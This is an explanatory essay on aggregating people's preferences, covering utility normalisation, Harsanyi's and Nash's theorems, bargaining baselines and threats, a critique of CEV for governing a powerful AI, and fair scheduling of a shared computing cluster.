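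Comparing people's utilities lets a rule weigh their claims, but it still leaves out their rights. Bordes and colleagues show that if independence holds, if the group is indifferent whenever every member is, and if people's possible utilities vary widely enough, then the social ranking can depend only on each person's utility. Two outcomes must therefore rank equally if each person has the same utility in both. If Ada has the same utility whether she names her own files or Ben names them for her, and nobody else's utility changes either, the rule can't prefer that she name them herself.

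### What a comparison could rest on

Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that we compare people by imagining ourselves in their places. Dev, who has no job today, imagines that a coin toss will decide whether he becomes Ada or Ben, with that person's tastes and hours. He then asks himself whether he would rather the spare hours went to Ada or to Ben. If he is indifferent between 10 more hours for Ada and 20 more for Ben, he judges the two gains equal, and the group can scale Ada's and Ben's utilities so that these gains count equally.

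However, Carla may do the same exercise and reach a different answer. Harsanyi thought that tastes have general causes, such as biology and upbringing, and that observers who understood these causes well enough would agree. But Dev could know exactly why Ada cares about proteins and still not know how much her caring counts compared with Ben's. He may also prefer waking up as Ada because he admires scientists, which mixes his own values into what was supposed to measure hers.

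Measures of feeling seem more objective. If utility means happiness, it is odd to say that nobody can compare a man being tortured with a man enjoying a television series. We could ask people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10. If only a few pathways in the body produce good feelings, researchers might one day record how strongly, how often and for how long each is active. But many preferences aren't about feelings. Ada may want her simulations to finish even if she never hears the result, and she may want this more than things that would make her happier. A happiness scale would let us compare her with Ben, but it would measure how she feels instead of what she wants.

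The remaining option is for the ten to adopt a convention that everyone has equal weight, and to admit that they are not measuring anything. Health economists do something similar when they count a year of full health as equally valuable whoever lives it. The ten then need a formula that defines equal weight.

The formula also determines whether the group contains a *utility monster*, a person who supposedly gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would give them nearly everything. If utility means happiness, such a person might exist and we could discover them. But if utility only represents preferences, a person becomes a utility monster only when the group adopts a scale that makes their utility numbers large. The ten must then either defend the scale and accept the result, or choose another.

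### The same range for everyone

The simplest convention, *range normalisation*, sets everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1:

*v*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − min *u*) / (max *u* − min *u*)

Here *u* is the person's original utility function and *v* is the rescaled one. Multiplying *u* by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so *v* doesn't change. The utilities first given for Ada and Ben, 0.7 and 0.5 for 50 hours, are already on this scale. The group adds up the rescaled utilities and chooses the outcome with the highest total. This method resembles a vote in which everyone scores the options on a fixed scale.

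Scaling everyone's preferences from 0 to 1 favours people who have little at stake. If Carla would mildly like to run a job and Ada's career depends on running hers, Carla's mild wish counts as much as Ada's need. A defender can reply that we have no basis for calling Carla's wish mild, since that requires the comparison the convention was meant to avoid. This reply is consistent, but it means the convention can't account for how strongly different people want things, which is what made comparing their preferences attractive.

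The range also depends on which outcomes are on the list, and this can have strange effects.

### The elephant nobody buys

Suppose only Ada and Ben have jobs, and each again values hours at the square root of their number, so 100 hours are worth 10. Ben also values an elephant at 90. An elephant would cost as much as the whole cluster, so buying one would leave no hours for anybody.

Ada's utilities run from 0 to 10. Ben's run from 0 to 100, because the best outcome he can imagine is having all the hours and the elephant too. Range normalisation therefore divides her utilities by 10 and his by 100, and his hours now have a tenth of the weight of hers. With *a* hours for Ada and *b* for Ben and no elephant, the total is:

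√*a* / 10 + √*b* / 100

The total is highest when an extra hour adds the same amount whether Ada or Ben gets it, which happens when √*b* is a tenth of √*a*. Ben then gets a hundredth as many hours as Ada, so she gets about 99 and he gets about 1.

| Outcome | Total if Ben has no wish for an elephant | Total if he has the wish |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours each | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| 99 hours for Ada, 1 for Ben | 1.09 | 1.00 |
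| An elephant and no hours | 0 | 0.90 |

Ben doesn't get the elephant, and wanting it takes nothing from his colleagues, but that wish lowers his share from 50 hours to 1. Neither person's preferences about hours have changed, but the group's ranking of the first two outcomes has reversed because of a third that it never chooses. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The convention avoids Arrow's and Sen's results by giving up that condition.

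Ben didn't choose to use most of his influence on an elephant, and he would do better if he hid the wish or got rid of it. This counts against defending the result on the grounds that everyone gets the same amount of influence. Other strong wishes have the same effect. If Dev wants an end to world hunger far more than he wants hours, his claim to hours also shrinks. When range normalisation covers everything people care about, those with strong global preferences therefore lose much of their say over their own resources.

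Suppose Dev instead wants there to be no elephant, and this is worth 90 to him. His hours lose as much weight as Ben's, even though he gets his wish. Perhaps he should give something up in return, but it is hard to say that he received anything, because the group refused the elephant over its price and would have done so without him.

One remedy is to measure each person's range over hours alone, which gives Ada and Ben equal ranges and 50 hours each. But if the group treats every question separately in this way, it can no longer tell when one question matters far more to Ben than another, so he can't accept fewer hours in exchange for more say over something he cares about more.

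Another remedy is to keep every wish on the list but weight it by how likely it is to come true. We can set each person's worst outcome to 0 and then divide their utilities by the utility they can expect to get. If the elephant has no chance, it drops out of the calculation and Ben's hours recover their full weight. But the chances depend on what the group will do, which in turn depends on the scale. In the extreme case, a scheduler could scale utilities separately for each plan, as though that plan were certain to happen. Everyone then expects what the plan gives them, and dividing that amount by itself gives 1. All plans that leave everyone above 0 therefore have the same total, and the scheduler can choose any of them. To prevent this, we have to get the chances from something other than the scheduler's own plans.

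### The same spread for everyone

*Variance normalisation* also uses probabilities, but it equalises how much people's utilities vary. It subtracts each person's average utility μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, which measures the typical distance from the average:

*v*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − μ) / σ, where σ² is the average of (*u*(*x*) − μ)², weighted by the probability of each outcome

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a geometric argument for variance normalisation in 2013, and the philosopher William MacAskill defended it in 2014 as a way to weigh rival moral theories. Part of its appeal is that exaggerating one preference reduces the weight given to another. Under range normalisation, Ada could report that 50 hours are worth 0 to her instead of 0.7. This raises the gap between her first and second choices from 0.3 to 1 and leaves the gap between her best and worst outcomes at 1. Under variance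 normalisation, with 100, 50 and 0 hours equally likely, the same lie still widens the first gap, from about 0.72 to 2.12, but it also increases her standard deviation, which shrinks the second gap from about 2.39 to 2.12. Supporters say that people then do best by reporting honestly, if everyone agrees about how likely each outcome is. People seldom agree about that, and if Ada is sure that she won't end up with 0 hours, she loses little by exaggerating.

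The method gives extra weight to people who care about one rare thing. Suppose there are 100 equally likely plans for the cluster. Dev likes one and is indifferent among the other 99, while each of his colleagues likes half of the plans and dislikes the rest. The rescaled gap between a liked plan and a disliked one is about 10.05 for Dev and 2 for each colleague, so he can get his favourite even if five colleagues all dislike it. He could block a plan just as easily if he objected only to that one and was indifferent among the rest. This extra weight may be right for someone with one vital interest, but the method also gives it to someone with a trivial fixation.

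Scaling by standard deviation helps Ben less than it first appears. If he has no chance of getting the elephant, it adds nothing to his standard deviation and he gets 50 hours. But suppose that Ada and Ben each have an even chance of getting 100 hours or none, and that there is also a 1% chance that a stranger will give Ben an elephant. His standard deviation is then about 10.3, against 5 for Ada. If no stranger appears and the group splits the hours to maximize the total of their scaled utilities, Ben gets about 19 hours, 31 fewer than he would if the elephant were impossible.

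### What a random dictator would do

To get probabilities that don't depend on the group's own plans, we can imagine drawing one person by lot and letting that person decide everything. Each person sets their worst outcome to 0 and divides their utilities by *r*, the average of what they would get under each of the *n* possible dictators:

*v*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) / *r*, where *r* = (*u*(*x*₁) + *u*(*x*₂) + … + *u*(*x*ₙ)) / *n*

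Here *x*₁ is what the first person would choose, *x*₂ what the second would, and so on. If no elephant were for sale at any price, Ada and Ben would each take all the hours as dictator. Both would have an average of 5 and get 50 hours each, so the method ignores wishes that nobody could grant.

But suppose the elephant is for sale. As dictator, Ben would sell the cluster to buy the elephant, which would give him 90 and Ada nothing. His average is then 45 and hers is still 5, so his hours get a ninth of the weight of hers. The group still doesn't buy the elephant, because its rescaled value is 2 and the group can get 2.01 from hours. Ben gets about 1.2 hours. He loses nearly all his hours because he values something he could have had only by taking the cluster away from everyone else.

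Oddly, the method can also cancel a majority's advantage. Suppose nine of the ten want to move the cluster to a new building and one wants it to stay, and each gets 1 if they get their way and 0 if they don't. Each of the nine would get their way under nine of the ten possible dictators, so their average is 0.9, while the other person's is 0.1. Dividing by these averages gives moving a total of 9 × 1/0.9 = 10 and staying a total of 1/0.1 = 10, so the two plans tie. They would also tie if the group split eight to two, because the rescaling gives people less weight the more others agree with them. If the group uses the lottery only to supply the probabilities for variance normalisation, all ten have the same standard deviation and the majority wins nine to one. But Ben still gets only 1.2 hours, because his standard deviation is nine times Ada's.

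It is also hard to justify using this particular lottery to set the scale. Nobody plans to hand the cluster to a random dictator, and if the ten failed to agree, they would more likely go back to first come, first served. The scale's zero could instead be what each person would get without an agreement, but that would favour those who do well without one. The Nash bargaining rule also measures gains from that point, but it multiplies them instead of adding them, so its choice doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility.

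## Choosing the rule that combines preferences

A common scale matters a great deal under some rules and not at all under others. Suppose only Ada and Ben have jobs today. On the group's scale, Ada gains 3 units of utility from every hour she gets, and Ben gains 1 from every hour he gets. If they don't agree, neither gets anything.

### Three answers to one dispute

The group could maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. If Ada gets *a* hours, the sum is 3*a* + (100 − *a*), which is 100 + 2*a*. Each hour moved from Ben to Ada raises the sum by 2, so Ada gets the whole cluster.

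It could instead equalise gains by making the smallest gain as large as possible. Ada and Ben gain equally when 3*a* = 100 − *a*, so she gets 25 hours, he gets 75, and each gains 75 units.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains. Here the product is 3*a* × (100 − *a*), which is highest when each person has 50 hours.

In the table, *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility. The *disagreement point* is what each person gets if they reach no agreement, and *d*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility there.

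| Rule | What it maximises | Hours to Ada / Ben | Units gained | Hours if we multiply Ben's units by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ | 100 / 0 | 300 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Equal gains | the smallest *u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ | 25 / 75 | 75 / 75 | about 77 / 23 |
| Nash product | (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ) | 50 / 50 | 150 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

Multiplying Ben's units by ten doesn't change what he wants, but it changes the division under two of the three rules. Maximising the sum now gives him everything because he seems to gain more from each hour. Equalising gains takes most of his hours away because he seems to need fewer of them. If Ben were dishonest, he would therefore exaggerate his gains under the sum rule and understate them under the equal-gains rule. Neither would help him under the Nash rule, because multiplying his units by ten makes the product ten times as large for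 every division, so the same division still has the largest product.

The best case for the sum is that people would choose it if they didn't know which position they would be in. Suppose Ada and Ben must pick a rule before they learn who will have the job that gains 3 units an hour, with equal odds for each. The sum gives each an even chance of 300 units or nothing, an average of 150. The Nash rule gives them 150 or 50, an average of 100, and equalising gains gives them 75 for certain. Anyone who maximises expected utility will pick the sum. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, a "veil of ignorance", but argued that people behind it would choose by the worst position they might end up in. The worst is 0 under the sum, 50 under the Nash rule and 75 under equal gains, so very cautious people would equalise.

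If Ada's projects are always worth three times as much as Ben's, maximising the sum never gives him an hour, and the fact that he might have been Ada is little comfort to him. Equalising gains protects him, and its defenders can say that nobody has to lose so that somebody better off can gain. With more people, the rule needs an addition, because (0, 100, 100) and (0, 0, 0) have the same smallest gain. The usual one is to raise the second-smallest gain once the smallest is as high as it can be, then the third-smallest, and so on.

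This protection can greatly reduce what other people gain. If Ben gained only 0.03 units an hour, he would get about 99 hours, and he and Ada would each gain about 3 units, although she could have gained 300.

The Nash rule avoids both extremes. At 50/50, moving an hour from Ada to Ben would cut her gain by 2% and raise his by 2%, and any further move would cut one person's gain by a larger percentage than it raised the other's. But a rule that ignores the size of people's units can't adjust when one person plainly gains more than the other. Even if everyone, including Ben, agrees that Ada benefits three times as much from an hour as he does, she still gets only half the hours.

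### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and R. M. Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that people's welfare should be added up. The paper credits Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding. By the time he wrote, economists had largely stopped using sums. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) opens with Abram Bergson's proposal to replace the sum with a function of any form, which each person would choose according to their own ethical judgments.

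Harsanyi proved that this choice is much less free than it looks. His theorem, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves sets it out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them.
- The group's preferences between gambles are consistent in the same way.
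- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if somebody also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.

The group must therefore rank everything by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ, with positive weights.

We can see why by plotting every plan as a point, with Ada's utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. If two plans share a point, both people are indifferent between them, so by the third condition the group is too. The group's utility for a plan therefore depends only on where its point lies.

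A coin toss between 100/0 and 0/100 gives Ada an average of 150 units and Ben an average of 50, so its point lies halfway between the points for the two divisions. If the chance of 100/0 is 70%, the point lies 70% of the way from 0/100 to 100/0. By the second condition, the group's utility for a gamble is the average of its utilities for the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The group's utility therefore changes at a constant rate along every straight line, and the only functions that do this are weighted sums, plus a constant that doesn't affect any decision. The weights must be positive because the group has to approve of a change that helps one person and leaves the other as they were.

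For Ada and Ben, a sure 50/50 split gives the same utilities as the coin toss, so under the theorem the group must value it at exactly the average of 100/0 and 0/100 and can't prefer it to both. At best it can tie with them, which happens if the group gives Ben's utility three times the weight of Ada's. Every other full division then ties too, so the Nash rule's choice of 50/50 is among the best available, but so is 90/10. An even split can be strictly best only if people's gains diminish as they get more hours, as in the earlier square-root examples.

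Many people find the second condition too strong for a group. If 100/0 and 0/100 tie, it requires the group to be indifferent between tossing a coin for the cluster and handing it to Ada. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives Ben a chance. One could answer that unfair treatment is a bad outcome and belongs in the description of what Ben gets. This preserves the condition, but the condition excludes little if the group may redescribe outcomes whenever its preferences look inconsistent.

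The third condition conflicts with caring about equality for its own sake. Suppose Ada and Ben each have a job to run, and the group can toss one of two coins. The first coin lets exactly one job finish, while the second makes both finish or both fail. Each job has an even chance of finishing with either coin, and neither Ada nor Ben minds which one the group tosses, so the third condition requires the group to be indifferent too. But someone who dislikes inequality would prefer the second coin because it always gives Ada and Ben the same outcome.

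### Whose weights, and a sum of what?

A group that accepts all three conditions still has to choose the weights. It could consistently count Ada a thousand times as heavily as Ben and still meet the conditions. "Equal weights" has no definite meaning until the group has chosen a normalisation. The theorem therefore establishes the form of the rule but doesn't settle any dispute over hours.

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised another objection, that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem only represent choices between gambles. Harsanyi thought he had defended utilitarianism, which is about the sum of people's welfare. Ada's utility for 50 hours was 0.7 because she was indifferent between 50 hours and a 70% chance of 100 hours. Fifty hours may do her 70% as much good as 100. Or they may do her only half as much good, and she requires a 70% chance because she dislikes risk. In that case,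 a group that adds up utilities gives her first 50 hours more weight than it would if it added up welfare, which is closer to giving priority to people who have little.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) bases the objection on what expected utility theory measures. The theory gives each person a function whose averages rank gambles correctly, but the cubes of those averages would rank them equally well. It therefore establishes only the order of the gambles, whereas a utilitarian sum depends on the size of the differences in utility. Weymark concedes that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds the reply inadequate on normative grounds.

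Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that, before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to a precise quantity that he could have missed. People could say which of two lives was better for someone, but their use of the word didn't fix a unique scale for how much better, so it didn't determine whether a second 50 hours does Ada as much good as the first 50. Harsanyi proposed a way to make the word precise and then asked whether utilitarianism was true in that sense. On this view, the dispute is only "a semantic storm in a teacup" about what a word means.

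I expect few groups can get rid of the problem so easily if they have another measure. Suppose Ada's colleagues can also ask her how satisfied she is on a scale from 0 to 10, and her answers don't match her choices between gambles. They then have two precise quantities, and they will divide the hours differently depending on which one they add up, even if they have no more reason to call one "well-being" than the other.

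### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's proof assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, which is reasonable for a coin toss but not for most real decisions. Suppose the cluster is getting a new cooling system. Ada gives it a 0.8 probability of working, and Ben gives it 0.2.

A cloud company offers Ada a bet in outside computing time. She gets 10 extra hours if the system works and gives up 20 if it fails. She expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours, so she wants the bet, and the bet affects no one else. The Pareto condition therefore requires the group to want her to take it. If the group has its own probability *q* that the system will work, 10*q* must be greater than 20(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above 2/3.

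The company offers Ben the reverse, 10 extra hours if the system fails and a loss of 20 if it works. He too expects to gain 4 hours, and the group must approve again. But this approval requires *q* to be below 1/3, which contradicts the earlier requirement that it be above 2/3.

The economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that when people differ in both their beliefs and their tastes, a group with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can't respect all their shared preferences, except in special cases or by following one person alone.

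One response is to stop deferring to agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say over their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts deserve no such deference. A scheduler with good temperature data could then use its own probability and turn down at least one of the bets. This seems right for a scheduler that the ten already trust. It helps less when Ada and Ben are still deciding whether to hand over the cluster, because each will judge the scheduler's plan by their own beliefs.

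Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, worked out in 2017 what an efficient agreement looks like in that situation. Let *h* be everything the system has observed so far, and let *P*(*h*) be the probability that a person gave to those observations in advance. A plan is efficient by Ada's and Ben's own lights if it maximises a weighted sum of what each of them expects:

*w*₁ × (sum over all *h* of *P*₁(*h*)*u*₁(*h*)) + *w*₂ × (sum over all *h* of *P*₂(*h*)*u*₂(*h*))

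The system can choose separately what to do after each *h*, so after observing *h* it should maximise *w*₁*P*₁(*h*)*u*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂(*h*)*u*₂. This multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, so influence shifts towards whoever predicted better.

The whole cluster has a value of 1 for both Ada and Ben, and they start with equal weights. If the cooling works, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, or 4 to 1, and Ada gets all the hours; if it fails, Ben gets them all. Each expects 80 hours from this plan, compared with 50 from an even split, so both gladly sign it. If Ada is right about three independent predictions of this kind, her weight becomes 64 times Ben's.

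The result is troubling even though nobody deceived Ben. His bad forecasts about cooling reduce his say over everything the system does afterwards, including questions that have nothing to do with cooling. Overconfident people will sign away the most influence, because they expect to win. Ada and Ben could reduce this danger by sharing their evidence before they sign, since their weights won't change if they come to agree on every probability.

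### What the product rule assumes

Critch's result, like Harsanyi's, leaves the starting weights open. Bargaining theory takes another approach and asks which single outcome reasonable parties would settle on. Nash derived his rule from four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the parties choose a Pareto efficient outcome.
- *Symmetry*: if their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Independence of units*: changing the zero or unit of anyone's utility function doesn't change the outcome.
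- *Independence of unchosen options*: if some options disappear and the agreed one doesn't, the agreement stands.

Only the product rule meets all four. To show this for two people, we can rescale their utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1). No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two people could mix a small chance of it with (1, 1) and get a product above 1. In a larger problem that contains every outcome whose utilities add up to 2 or less, the two people are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1). Removing the outcomes that aren't available in the real problem doesn't change this choice, so the real problem has the same answer.

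The fourth condition is the most disputed. Suppose Ada and Ben share some code, and each person's utility is the percentage of their own project that gets done. With the old code, either of them can finish completely while the other does nothing, or both can reach 75%. The Nash rule selects 75/75. Better code then lets Ada finish completely while Ben reaches 70%. For any given amount that Ada completes, Ben can now complete at least as much as he could before. But the product of their utilities is now highest at 100/70, so the rule selects that outcome and Ben completes 5 percentage points less of his project than he did with the old code.

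In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that prevents this. They replaced the fourth condition with one under which an expansion of this kind can't hurt Ben. Their rule starts from the best result each person could get without leaving the other below the disagreement point. It then gives everyone the same fraction of their best result, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Ada and Ben still get 75 each with the old code, and they get about 77 each with the new code.

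The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also gives odd results. In the example of dividing hours, if Ada's job can use at most 50, the Nash rule gives Ada and Ben 50 each. Ben could use up to 100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule must give him twice as much as Ada, which is about 67 hours for him and 33 for her. Ada loses about 17 hours that she could have used, only because Ben could have used even more.

Extravagant wishes can affect the Nash rule too. In the earlier case, Ben values an elephant at 90, and he and Ada both value hours at the square root of their number. Buying the elephant outright leaves no hours for Ada, so the product is 0, and the rule selects 50 hours each, with a product of about 7.07 × 7.07 = 50. But a coin toss between the elephant for Ben and all the hours for Ada gives them averages of 45 and 5, with a product of 225. So if the parties can gamble, the wish that lost Ben his hours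 under range normalisation gives him about an even chance of an elephant under the Nash rule.

### What happens without a deal

Every bargaining rule also needs a disagreement point, and changing that point can affect the outcome more than changing the rule. If Ada and Ben are dividing hours and both value each additional hour as much as the last, the Nash rule gives each of them the hours they would get without an agreement, plus half of the remaining hours.

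The obvious choice for the no-deal outcome is what would really happen without a deal. Suppose Ada and Ben would race to submit jobs, leaving Ada with 60 hours, Ben with 20, and the other 20 wasted by crashes. The Nash rule then gives Ada 70 hours and Ben 30. Ada is likely to accept this, since she can't do worse than she would without a deal, but the rule preserves an advantage that may come only from typing faster. People or animals who can't withhold anything would get very little from such a bargain.

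This baseline also invites threats. Suppose we measure utility so that Ada's and Ben's gains from the cluster add up to 100, and neither gains anything if they disagree. The result is (50, 50). Now suppose Ben can delete Ada's old results, which would lower her utility by 100 and leave his unchanged. If he commits to doing so unless they reach a deal, the disagreement point becomes (−100, 0). Each of them can gain 100 from there, so the result is (0, 100), and Ada gives up all her gains from the cluster to keep results she already had.

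The group could exclude threats by basing the baseline on what each person would do in their own interest if no bargain were possible. Ben gains nothing by deleting the files, so the baseline returns to (0, 0). But he can get around this by convincing the others that he would enjoy deleting them.

Equal division is a second candidate. When Ada and Ben are dividing only hours, a 50/50 split is already efficient, so bargaining doesn't change it. If they are also dividing storage, they can start with equal amounts of both and trade. But equal division has no clear meaning when the question is whether to move the cluster to another building.

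A random dictator is attractive as a baseline mainly because it makes sense for any question. The imaginary lottery that could set people's scales can also set the point from which they bargain, which is how well each person would do on average across the possible dictators. This baseline seems to treat everyone equally, and it doesn't depend on who makes a request first.

### How hostility pays

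On the same scale, where gains add up to 100, Ada and Ben each have an even chance of being dictator. If each would take everything, the outcome is (100, 0) when Ada is dictator and (0, 100) when Ben is. The average, (50, 50), leaves nothing to bargain over, so it is also the final result.

Suppose that Ben dislikes Ada, and that as dictator he would take everything and also harm her by 100. The outcome under his dictatorship would then be (−100, 100). Ada's average falls to (100 − 100)/2 = 0, while Ben's is still 50, so the baseline is (0, 50). That leaves 50 of the available 100 to split equally, which gives (25, 75). Ben has gained 25 from his hostility without carrying out the harm. If he would harm her by 200, the baseline is (−50, 50) and he gets all 100.

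Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* makes this objection to a proposal for governing a very powerful AI system. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that such a system should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. In the version Cederborg criticises, a delegate for each person negotiates and votes on what the system should do. The delegates must act as though a lottery among the votes will decide the outcome, although it won't.

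Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer. Their delegates believe that even a few votes have some chance of winning, so they would vote for the worst punishment the system can devise, but they would give up that small chance in return for a high probability of a milder punishment. The other delegates also have to act as though the fanatics might win, so they agree to vote for the milder punishment. That punishment can still be horrific, because it only has to be much less bad than the worst one a powerful system could devise.

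One fanatic among 100 people can be enough to cause this. Suppose the other 99 would each choose a future worth 1 to each of them, and the fanatic would choose one worth −100 to each of them. Their average under the lottery is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would therefore do better to accept a deal worth 0, in which the fanatic gets everything and they get nothing.

Cederborg points out that replacing the imaginary lottery with majority rule would let any solid majority, however narrow, do whatever it liked to everyone else.

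His own remedy changes which preferences the system adopts. It would ignore a preference about Ada unless the preference shows concern for her well-being or she would approve of the system taking it into account. Ben's wish to hurt her meets neither condition, so as dictator he would only take everything, and the result would return to (50, 50). This resembles the filters Dworkin and Harsanyi proposed, except that Ada can approve a preference that would otherwise be ignored.

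But it isn't always clear whom a preference is about. Ben might say that he has no wishes about Ada and only wants the cluster to have a righteous scheduler, and that a righteous scheduler would punish people like her. He keeps his advantage unless the rule excludes this preference, but a rule broad enough to exclude it may also discard Ada's wish that Ben return hours he stole from her, since he wouldn't approve of that wish and it isn't for his benefit.

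Another remedy keeps the lottery but lets the dictator choose only plans that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a deal. If each person would have 20 without a deal, the best plan Ada can choose for herself is (80, 20), and the best Ben can choose for himself is (20, 80). The average is again (50, 50), no matter how much Ben wants to hurt Ada.

This limit works badly when somebody counts other people's gains as losses. Suppose ten people share 20 spare hours, and for one of them, every hour a colleague gets is as bad as losing an hour of his own. A plan leaves him no worse off only if he gets at least as many hours as the other nine combined. He could get 11 hours while the others get 1 each, and everyone would be better off by their own standards, but his hostility would have raised his share from an equal 2 hours to 11. If no number of hours would make him accept a scheduler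 that doesn't punish his colleagues, no plan can satisfy the limit.

This can happen even without hatred. Two people may want the same sacred site restored in incompatible ways, and each may prefer no scheduler to one that doesn't restore it their way. Either demand would be easy to meet alone, but any scheduler would leave at least one of them worse off than having none.

The other nine could also make an agreement without the hostile person. If he has nothing to offer except his objections, they lose nothing by leaving him out. This is reasonable for a club he can leave, but an AI system that governs everyone would still govern him, and he would have no protection against the people who judged his preferences hostile.

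With equal division as the baseline, Ben gains nothing by hating Ada. Each starts with 50 hours and can use them without the other's permission. Ben's hostility can still make him refuse trades that would help them both, but it can't lower Ada's starting point as long as something keeps him out of her half of the cluster.

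## Dividing a computing cluster among its users

People who run shared computers usually use procedures that need much less information than calculating each user's utility would. The simplest is a queue, which needs only a record of who came first. If Ada submits a job at midnight that will take all 100 of the day's computing hours, and Carla submits a half-hour job a minute later, Carla waits until the next day.

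Hadoop is software for processing data on many machines at once, and its *Fair Scheduler Guide* describes an alternative. A job that is alone on the cluster uses all of it. When other jobs arrive, the scheduler assigns them capacity as capacity becomes free, until every job gets roughly the same amount of processor time. Carla's job then finishes soon, and Ada's finishes only slightly later than it otherwise would.

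### Equal shares and leftovers

The ten could instead give everyone a fixed 10 hours a day. This requires no information about what people want, so nobody can gain by lying. But if the eight people other than Ada and Ben can each use only 5 hours today, 40 hours go unused even though Ada and Ben both want more.

*Max-min fairness* puts those hours to use. The scheduler raises everyone's allocation at the same rate, stops for each person once they have all they can use, and continues with the rest. The eight get 5 hours each, and Ada and Ben get 30 each. This applies the earlier rule of making the smallest gain as large as possible to hours instead of utility, so it needs no common scale, only the number of hours each person can use.

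The drawback is that the scheduler treats an hour for Ada's doctorate the same as an hour for Ben's game. The group can correct this by giving the projects weights, but somebody has to choose them. If Ben's project has twice the weight of Ada's, he gets 40 of their 60 hours and she gets 20.

The scheduler usually asks people how much they can use, and they may exaggerate. Suppose it divided 100 hours of cluster time between Ada and Ben in proportion to their requests. If each asks for 100 hours, each gets 50. If Ben instead asks for 300, he gets 75, and if Ada responds by asking for 900, she gets 75. Before long, their requests carry no information about what either needs.

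Max-min fairness avoids this problem because it is *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Ben gets 30 hours whether he asks for 100 or 300. If Carla can use 5 hours and asks for 10, she gets 5 hours she can't use, and if she asks for 3, she loses 2 hours she could have used.

### Processors and memory together

Most jobs need both processors and memory, in proportions that vary from job to job. One older method divides each machine into a fixed number of slots and shares the slots equally among users. Jobs that need a lot of memory overload the machine if it has many slots, while part of the machine stands idle if it has few.

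Another method adds up each person's shares of all the resources and equalises the totals. Suppose Carla and Dev share 70 processors and 70 GB of memory. Each of Carla's tasks needs 2 processors and 2 GB, and each of Dev's needs 1 processor and 2 GB. The method gives Carla 15 tasks, which use 30 processors and 30 GB, and gives Dev 20 tasks, which use 20 processors and 40 GB. But Carla could run 17.5 tasks with half of the processors and memory, so the method leaves her worse off than an equal split would.

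Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed a rule that prevents this. A person's *dominant resource* is the one they hold the largest fraction of, and the rule applies max-min fairness to those fractions. The paper's slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, give an example with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Suppose each of Ada's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. One of Ada's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. One of Ben's takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so his dominant resource is processors.

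If Ada runs *a* tasks and Ben runs *b*, their dominant shares are equal when:

2*a*/9 = *b*/3, so *b* = 2*a*/3

The processors run out when *a* + 3*b* = 9, which gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. Ada has 3 processors and 12 GB, and Ben has 6 processors and 2 GB. Each holds two thirds of the resource they use most. The remaining 4 GB stay idle because no processor is free to use them. Both run more tasks than they could on a private half of the cluster, where Ada could run 2.25 and Ben 1.5.

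Whenever there is room, the scheduler starts a task for whoever has the smallest dominant share, so it doesn't have to solve any equations. If it begins with Ada, her share rises to 2/9. It then starts a task for Ben, whose share rises to 1/3, another for Ada (4/9), another for Ben (2/3) and a last one for Ada (2/3). It needs only each task's resource use, which operators can measure instead of asking users.

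Alone on the cluster, Ada could run 4.5 tasks and Ben could run 3, so each also achieves two thirds of their own maximum. The rule therefore does imply a common scale, on which having the whole cluster is worth the same to everybody. As long as neither of them runs out of tasks, the rule gives the same answer as the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rule. Like range normalisation, it doesn't account for how much people have at stake.

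Extra equipment can make someone worse off. Suppose the group doubles the memory to 36 GB. Each of Ada's tasks now takes 1/9 of the memory, so equalizing dominant shares gives her three tasks for every one of Ben's. She gets 4.5 tasks and he gets 1.5, half a task fewer than before. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no rule can always prevent such losses if it is also efficient and guarantees each of *n* users at least 1/*n* of some resource.

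### Trading from an equal start

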